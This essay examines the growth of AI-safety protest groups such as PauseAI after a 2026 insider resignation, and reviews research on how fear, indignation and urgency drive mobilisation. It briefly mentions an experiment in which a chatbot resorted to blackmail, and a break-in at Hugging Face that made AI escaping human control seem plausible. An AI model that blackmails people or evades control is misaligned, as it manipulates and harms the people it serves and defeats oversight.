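A thousand people would be the largest crowd PauseAI had ever drawn, but its protests were already growing. PauseAI UK reckoned that attendance had doubled about every seven months, and a reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* worked out that this would mean 600 protesters by October 2026. The rally came 8.7 months after the February march, so on the same trend one would expect

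300 × 2^(8.7 ÷ 7) ≈ 710 people.

The reported turnout is about 40 per cent higher than the seven-month trend gives. Coxon could have caused the difference, or the doubling time could be wrong. Doubling every five months would have produced 1,000 people without him. But only about half of February's marchers came with PauseAI. If the seven-month trend starts from those 150 people, it gives about 360, and the rally drew nearly three times that. The turnout figures are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

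The numbers do show that few of the people who signed up went on to protest. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Even if everyone at the November rally had signed up in September, which is surely not the case, at most 5 per cent of those who signed up came. That is close to the share at the Dutch peace demonstration. Some of the people who signed up will have lived hundreds of miles from the rally, and others may have written to their member of parliament instead.

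Retention is even harder to judge. In mid-2026, PauseAI's leaders wrote that newcomers were already arriving faster than they could take them in, and that the group's money would run out in October. They were still setting up a database to record whom they had contacted and who had replied. A group in that position could easily lose most of a sudden intake because nobody called them back, even if they still cared. PauseAI has published no figure for how many of the September newcomers were still active in December, so it is unknown whether it lost them.

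### Did people come in blocs?

The autumn crowds may have come through organisations they already belonged to. The obvious example is Irreplaceable, which KQED reports was founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade union leaders, and launched in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI". It therefore existed before Coxon resigned, and its founders brought long lists of contacts. A walkout across 50 cities within three months of the group's launch is hard to explain without those existing organisations.

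Pull The Plug has similar origins. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set it up at the end of 2025 with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Extinction Rebellion also helped to organise the December march. An environmental activist who followed Lurken to her new cause had a network tie to it, even if that person had never met an AI researcher.

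The clearest evidence that the organisers expected marchers to arrive with others is Pull The Plug's web form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*. It let people name their organisation and choose a "bloc" to march in: climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union, student or other. The group's home page, *Let People Control AI*, advertised an evening of placard-making with food provided, and urged supporters to get their friends together and book a bus.

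The call to march lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres, copyright and harm to marginalised groups, but doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. Someone who came for those reasons was protesting about AI but hadn't joined AI safety, so it would be a mistake to count the December crowd among Coxon's recruits.

Organisations had been declaring their support for months. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the union federation in McCarthy and Zald's Medicare example, also endorsed it.

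Still, an organisation may give its endorsement without bringing any members. San Francisco has plenty of union members and climate activists, but only two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI, which is few for an alliance of that size. Bloc recruitment explains who planned the autumn protests better than it explains the September sign-ups, which came within days of Coxon's post and went to an organisation with no unions or churches behind it.

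Some people came to the February march in much smaller groups. Transformer's reporter talked to three picture-book authors and illustrators who had come together, one carrying a flag that had taken her six hours to make. She feared that AI companies were copying her work and replacing her, a grievance about her own livelihood. Another marcher, Callum Burns-Curd, had a master's degree in computational intelligence and doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, but the speed of progress had alarmed him. He is one of the few protesters on record whose reason sounds like a reaction to capability jumps.

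PauseAI's leaders later wrote that people who had joined that march because of AI's present harms came to agree, at the assembly afterwards, on the demand for a pause. One attendee disputed this, recalling that each table listed its worries and read them out, and that nobody appeared to change their mind.

Activists disagree about whether such alliances are worth having. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, has argued that a broad movement would be captured by crude slogans and muddy the policy debate. Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety in 2021, expects passionate people who misunderstand the problem to overwhelm the movement, citing data centres' water use as an example. By October, a placard outside OpenAI carried the slogan "Water For People, Not Data Centers". But Felix De Simone of PauseAI US welcomes anyone who supports a pause, whatever their reasons.

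### The charge that the panic was manufactured

Two days after Coxon resigned, Stauffer (2026) pointed out in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Other sceptics said instead that AI companies were advertising how powerful their products were. Foot also mentions a suspicion that the warnings were brinkmanship between the United States and China.

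Coxon had anticipated the marketing charge and denied it in his thread, writing that executives and senior researchers tend to tone down their fears for the press. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said he would give up his shares in the company for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo's writers wondered whether he would still feel that way after Anthropic went public. Miller told Foot that he understood why people might suspect a marketing stunt and that he wished it were a hoax.

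This would have been odd marketing, because Hubinger's statement that his employer was not clearly on track to solve the problem reached 40 million screens while the company was planning to go public. Coxon also accused the company of irresponsibility, which is harder to turn into a selling point than the claim that its product might end the world. That claim is arguably a boast about the product, and some investors may well hear it as one.

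The suspicion that someone is paying for the protests has slightly more basis. Critics of the movement have asked whether foreign money supports it, and PauseAI has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. But PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries since 2023, while Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, started with more than $100 million. PauseAI, the movement's main protest group, had only four months' money left in June, and anyone trying to fund a panic would presumably have given it more.

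The funding fits McCarthy and Zald's view that organisers could help to create discontent. Recruits can still be sincere when a donor pays for the Discord server and the leaflets, because a student who reads a leaflet can be just as frightened whoever paid for it.

Lichtenberg offers an explanation that doesn't require a conspiracy. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so more people repeat it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and which claim spreads may depend on something trivial, such as who happened to share it in the first hour. On this account, Coxon's enormous audience is no reason to think Coxon better informed than Sharma, and the difference in their audiences may be partly luck.

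### Why an accusation did what model releases had not

Comparing the September 2026 surge with the response to earlier events is not quite fair, because people shaken by AlphaGo in 2016 or GPT-3 in 2020 had no AI protest group to join, and those shaken by ChatGPT would have had to wait five months for one. Some of September's newcomers may have been ready to join for years. Releases after May 2023 are a better comparison, because by then anyone with an internet connection could join PauseAI. If Miller remembers correctly, none of those releases produced anything like the September surge.

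Coxon's message gave people somebody to blame, which the releases had not done. Coxon named two companies and alleged that the people there knew of the danger and carried on, which turns a forecast into a charge of recklessness. "Gambling with our lives" is a good condensing symbol because its four words convey the danger, the culprits and the lack of consent. Replying from inside the company, Hubinger confirmed the most shocking part of the charge.

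His complaint didn't depend on any new capability. He told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he feared AI being used to make itself more intelligent, not today's models. A viewer unimpressed by chatbots could be appalled by that without changing their mind about what chatbots can do.

Insiders had made accusations before, but few people joined anything as a result. Lichtenberg calls Leike's 2024 resignation post nearly identical to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A reader could agree with that complaint about a company's priorities without feeling personally threatened. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" but, in those words at least, held nobody responsible. Hinton deliberately avoided blaming Google in 2023. Coxon told readers that they might die, who would be responsible, and that those responsible knew of the danger.

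The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the public had also changed. When Hinton left Google, hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres. By the time Coxon left Anthropic, polls showed majorities opposed to building them quickly, and governors of both parties had moved to pause or restrict them. Lichtenberg thinks this opposition made the audience more receptive, because people who already resented AI companies over their electricity bills more readily believed the worst of them. The hacking of Hugging Face had also made the idea of a machine escaping human control sound more plausible.

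Forlini's main criticism is that Coxon gave people nothing to do. Coxon offered no documents, named no executive who should resign and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Offering so few specifics is a serious weakness in a whistleblower, and it may explain why so much of the response consisted of views. PauseAI partly made up for this, because it already had a demand and a sign-up page.

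Some people in AI safety concluded that alarm about AI still has to spread between friends. In *Memo*, a plan published on 24 November, Grace (2026) proposes a membership group called Firebell, whose members endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then recruit others. Her suggestions include ringing bells across a city at eight every evening, writing to friends, and raising the subject with family at Thanksgiving.

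## Studies of fear, anger and urgency

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon told people that AI might kill them and that two companies were gambling with their lives. That message gave people reasons to be both afraid and angry, so we can't tell from the response which emotion made them sign up. Sociologists and psychologists have theories about what each emotion does, and since 2024 several groups have run experiments on warnings about AI. Most of these experiments measured what people believed or said they would do, and very few measured what they did.

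### Fright and indignation

Jasper (2012), in *Las emociones y los movimientos sociales*, the Spanish translation of a 2011 review, says the word "emotion" covers feelings that work quite differently. Reflex emotions such as fear and surprise come quickly, show in the face and body, and soon subside. Moral emotions rest on ideas of right and wrong and can last for years. Anger can be a reflex, as when a person flares up at a rude driver, or a moral emotion, as when they feel a considered indignation at a callous government.

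Fear can be useful. Jasper draws on the political scientist George Marcus and his colleagues, who found that voters who feel threatened stop relying on habit, look for more information and think about it more carefully. If so, an alarming new model should lead people to read about AI, and only some of them would go on to join a protest. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI, for example, took six months to decide what to do.

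Indignation needs a target. Jasper thinks it mobilises people especially well when they feel betrayed, for instance by their own government. Anthropic had presented itself as more careful than its rivals, so by calling it reckless, Coxon was also accusing it of betrayal.

People are also more likely to act if they think it will do some good. Jasper calls the pairing of a painful emotion with a hopeful one a moral battery, because the contrast between them gives people the energy to act. Animal rights magazines, for instance, alternated articles about abused animals with articles about happy, rescued ones. Jasper suggests that being confident of having an effect may be the greatest incentive.

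*Podcasts as a Medium for Participation in Collective Action* (2025), a study of podcasts about Black Lives Matter, gives this some support. Sentences that called for action were less likely than others to express fear, disgust or sadness, and more likely to express optimism or caring. Anger was less common than usual in sentences about carrying out an action. But this shows only how people talk about protest, and the speakers may have been angry when they first joined.

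Some people protest with hardly any hope of success. Goodwin and Jasper cite Derrick Bell's work on black civil rights protesters, many of whom acted for the sake of dignity and didn't necessarily expect to win equal rights. Elisabeth Wood also found that Salvadoran peasants took pride in rebelling whatever their chances. But both groups were defying people who had humiliated them, and few AI protesters are in that position.

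### A threat and something to do about it

Most research on frightening messages comes from public health. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets had a greater effect on students' attitudes and intentions, but made little difference to who went for the injection. About 28 per cent of students who also received a map to the health centre and help with planning a visit went, compared with 3 per cent of those who didn't receive them.

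The communication researcher Kim Witte turned such findings into a theory in 1992. Under the theory, people first judge how serious a threat is, then whether there is an effective response they can carry out. People who see such a response deal with the danger, while people who see none deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is manipulative.

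The evidence that people turn away from frightening messages is weaker than the theory suggests. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages had a modest effect in the intended direction. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do, but they found no circumstances in which fear backfired. A warning without a remedy is probably less effective, but it needn't drive people away.

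Most of those messages concerned things people can do for themselves, such as getting vaccinated. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from superintelligence, and the remedies that campaigners propose work only if governments or companies adopt them. A frightened reader has to believe both that a pause would help and that joining a campaign would make one more likely. After Coxon's thread, the closest equivalent to Leventhal's map was PauseAI's sign-up page.

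### What warnings about AI do to beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so they differed mainly in content.

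The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31 points, but this result lost statistical significance when Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They found no consistent evidence that these headlines distracted people from present harms, which participants thought more likely than a catastrophe.

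Five headlines can move beliefs a little. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their published analysis focuses on beliefs.

An hour-long talk seems to have had more effect on some people. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

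| How much they had heard before | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

Nobody in the group that had heard only a little lowered their estimate, though some of these newcomers should have if people generally defend themselves against reminders of death. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and the speaker helped to write the study. The experts' results show little, since there were only ten experts and two of them changed their answers.

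The campaigner Wilson reports an even quicker effect in his pilot experiment. After people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. They may have said so out of politeness to the campaigner who gave them the material.

### Can extinction warnings build a movement?

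*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talking about extinction is a poor way to build a mass movement. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who are concerned about AI and want such a movement.

They give three psychological reasons. People reminded of death tend to cling to their existing beliefs, an idea psychologists call terror management theory. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. And they take less interest in dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

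Trippenbach and colleagues add that three years of famous warnings had not led to mass mobilisation. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

To find out what might work better, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

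This method forces people to rank the messages, so one theme has to come last even if all 18 would have moved them. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but participants didn't have to do either. The focus groups also give some reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

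A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Social Change Lab randomised 3,467 adults in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act after they read about different harms from AI. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 out of 100. Saying one is willing to act is easier than acting, so real action would presumably be rarer still.

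The low ranking of extinction fits the fears Americans mention to researchers. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), a representative group of 330 people brought up lost jobs 144 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times.

It is less clear that fear of death explains the result. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines why some Americans rejected the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction. They most often said that other problems mattered more, and 23.4 per cent didn't believe AI would cause extinction. These sound like ordinary disagreements, but people defending themselves against the thought of death might well give the same answers.

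People don't avoid the subject online. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a YouTube video by Drew Spartz about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". Frightening titles can attract attention, but watching a video is a much smaller step than joining a group.

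The sign-ups of September 2026 may be compatible with the findings of Trippenbach and colleagues, even though they look like a refutation. A warning that AI could kill everyone apparently brought tens of thousands of people to PauseAI's British campaign within days. If 20,000 British adults signed up, that would be about one in 2,750, so a representative sample of 3,467 would contain one or two of them. Experiments that measure the average person's reaction can't tell us much about such a small minority, and a protest movement can grow very fast by recruiting only from it.

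Trippenbach and colleagues allow for this minority in a footnote, calling people in AI safety unusual in being able to act on warnings of mortal danger. The September sign-ups suggest that there are more such people than the size of earlier protests implied. They don't refute the claim that extinction warnings fail to mobilise most people or to sustain a movement, since few of those who signed up came to the November rally.

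Coxon also named culprits, and his audience had recently heard about the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that reacted to messages about AI that July and August. The story that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with catastrophe. By September the public had heard much the same story in the news, in roughly the same order. An extinction warning may persuade more people when it comes at the end of such a story.

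Researchers could fairly easily test how much the accusation mattered. They could show one group Coxon's thread with the lines blaming the companies and another group the thread without them, give everyone the same link to a campaign, and count who joined from each group. They would need a very large sample, because so few people join campaigns.

### More infatuated than fearful?

In a 2025 Waging Nonviolence article, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a writer from Social Change Lab asked why so few people were protesting. A movement needs grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities, and AI safety was short of most of them. The writer thought people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it" because they loved playing with chatbots and the dangers felt abstract or distant.

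Opinion polls suggest otherwise. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI already far outweighed excitement. The 330 participants in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* also mentioned more fears than hopes, with 493 mentions of fears and 284 of hopes across the common themes. *Mapping Technological Futures* (2025) did find more hope than anxiety, but it studied social media posts by opinion leaders on technology, who are not typical of the public.

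The judgement is easier to defend as a description of behaviour. People were increasingly using chatbots while telling pollsters that they worried about them. The grievance that Waging Nonviolence puts first is anger at a shared injustice, which worry can't easily replace. The article describes trigger events as amplifying existing movements, which is roughly what happened to PauseAI a year later.

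Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that when people dread "AI" as a single thing with a will of its own, they stop looking at the companies and individuals who make decisions about it. They also think AI executives encourage this dread because it makes their products seem powerful. Their argument is mostly conceptual, but it is consistent with Jasper's point about the need for a target. It applies less well to Coxon, who told people to be afraid of what companies were doing.

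### Leicht's case against mobilising the public

Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement would do harm even if campaigners managed to build one. He published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* two weeks before Soares and Yudkowsky's book came out in September 2025.

Leicht argues that people in movements commit to a specific demand and regard changing it as betrayal, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would by then have been asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. There is no such visible measure for the risk of extinction, so Leicht expects a safety movement to get stuck on old demands or drift towards easier causes, such as general hostility to technology companies.

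He also fears that organisers would discredit support that already exists. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks public opposition mattered because politicians believed it was genuine. If funders are seen to have organised the next wave of phone calls, politicians can dismiss all of them. Careful policy researchers might then be blamed for what the protesters did. He would prefer small groups with their own concerns, such as young people, artists or workers.

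He was right that many voters already agreed with safety advocates. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (June 2026) found that voters preferred mandatory pre-release review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. But agreement puts little pressure on politicians if voters care more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

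He also predicted his opponents' attacks fairly well. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI safety, and that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". It is harder to say whether such accusations have reduced careful researchers' influence.

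The surge of September 2026 fits Leicht's argument less well. An employee's resignation set it off, and no funder seems to have planned it. Leicht could still reply that the newcomers joined an organisation whose main demand is a pause, the sort of fixed demand he warned about.

### Short timelines

People in AI safety use "short timelines" to mean the belief that extremely capable AI will arrive within a few years. This belief can make a person act sooner without making them angrier or more frightened.

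If someone thinks there are 20 years left to make AI safe, delaying a career change by a year uses up 5 per cent of that time. With two years left, it uses up half. The deadline also affects which options are worthwhile. A five-year doctorate would leave 15 years of useful work in the first case but couldn't be finished in time in the second, whereas a person could join a protest group immediately in either. Short timelines should therefore favour recruits who already have the skills the field needs, and push strangers without them towards campaigning.

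The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines sharply on 10 November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that every author now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The forecast came two months too late to explain the September sign-ups, but it does name a slowdown as something that would change the outcome, which gives a frightened reader something to campaign for.

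The same belief can lead to despair, because a short deadline makes it less likely that anything will work in time. On 1 April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that people should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. He was playfully vague about whether the post was an April Fools' joke.

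The post was actually an argument for carrying on. Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, this is

log₂(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 1.01 units, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent adds about 0.06, so the same percentage point counts nearly 18 times as much when the situation is almost hopeless. Someone who adopts this measure can feel the work is worthwhile without expecting it to succeed, much like the civil rights protesters in Bell's account. Readers who noticed only the first paragraph may just have felt worse.

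Individual testimony is mixed. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around, yet he was about to go on tour to promote his book. Hofstadter, by contrast, saw no way back. Such interviews can't show how common despair is in AI safety, particularly since people who gave up and left are the hardest to find. Even committed activists wear out. Goodwin and Jasper cite the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought people retreat into private life because movements demand too much of them. People who believe the deadline is two years away probably demand even more of themselves.

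Urgency can also make people reckless. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an online account in the name of the man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is weak evidence of a motive, because many people posted about the book without attacking anyone. Yudkowsky anticipated the problem in a 2022 post, in which he told readers not to abandon their ethics in response to a desperate situation.

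Making a distant future vivid may not be enough to produce urgency. In a climate study, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 people read either a factual report or a letter from an imaginary person or child living in the future. The letters did not make their readers noticeably more willing to support climate policies or donate to a reforestation charity.

A movement can also become urgent without a deadline. Goodwin and Jasper describe Michael Young's study of American evangelicals in the 1830s, who began to demand an immediate end to slavery. Slavery had existed for generations, but they had come to see it as a sin, so phasing it out over 20 years was not acceptable to them. Similarly, someone who thinks AI companies are wrong to gamble with other people's lives has a reason to object today, whether the forecast is for 2027 or 2047.

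### Which emotion moved whom

People in the AI safety field seem to have acted mostly on urgency and a conviction that the arguments were right. Jeremie Harris acted after extrapolating a trend, and Hinton and Bengio after shortening their forecasts. Trippenbach and colleagues write that everyone in the community was "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", but they give no data for this. The large surveys of how people joined covered organisations and friends, so their results don't distinguish researchers who joined out of terror from those who joined out of curiosity.

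In the AI protest movement, fear seems to have come first for many early volunteers, such as Laiba Rehman, who became convinced that AI might kill everyone. Indignation probably brought in more people in September 2026, but the evidence is a single surge after one accusation. Nobody has published a survey of what the newcomers felt, and some may have been too frightened to care who was to blame.

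The general public is worried about AI, mainly about jobs, but most people have not acted on that worry. Moral objections to AI predicted less use of it, and this is the best evidence linking a feeling to behaviour because the researchers recorded the objections before the use. There is no comparable evidence for the other two groups.
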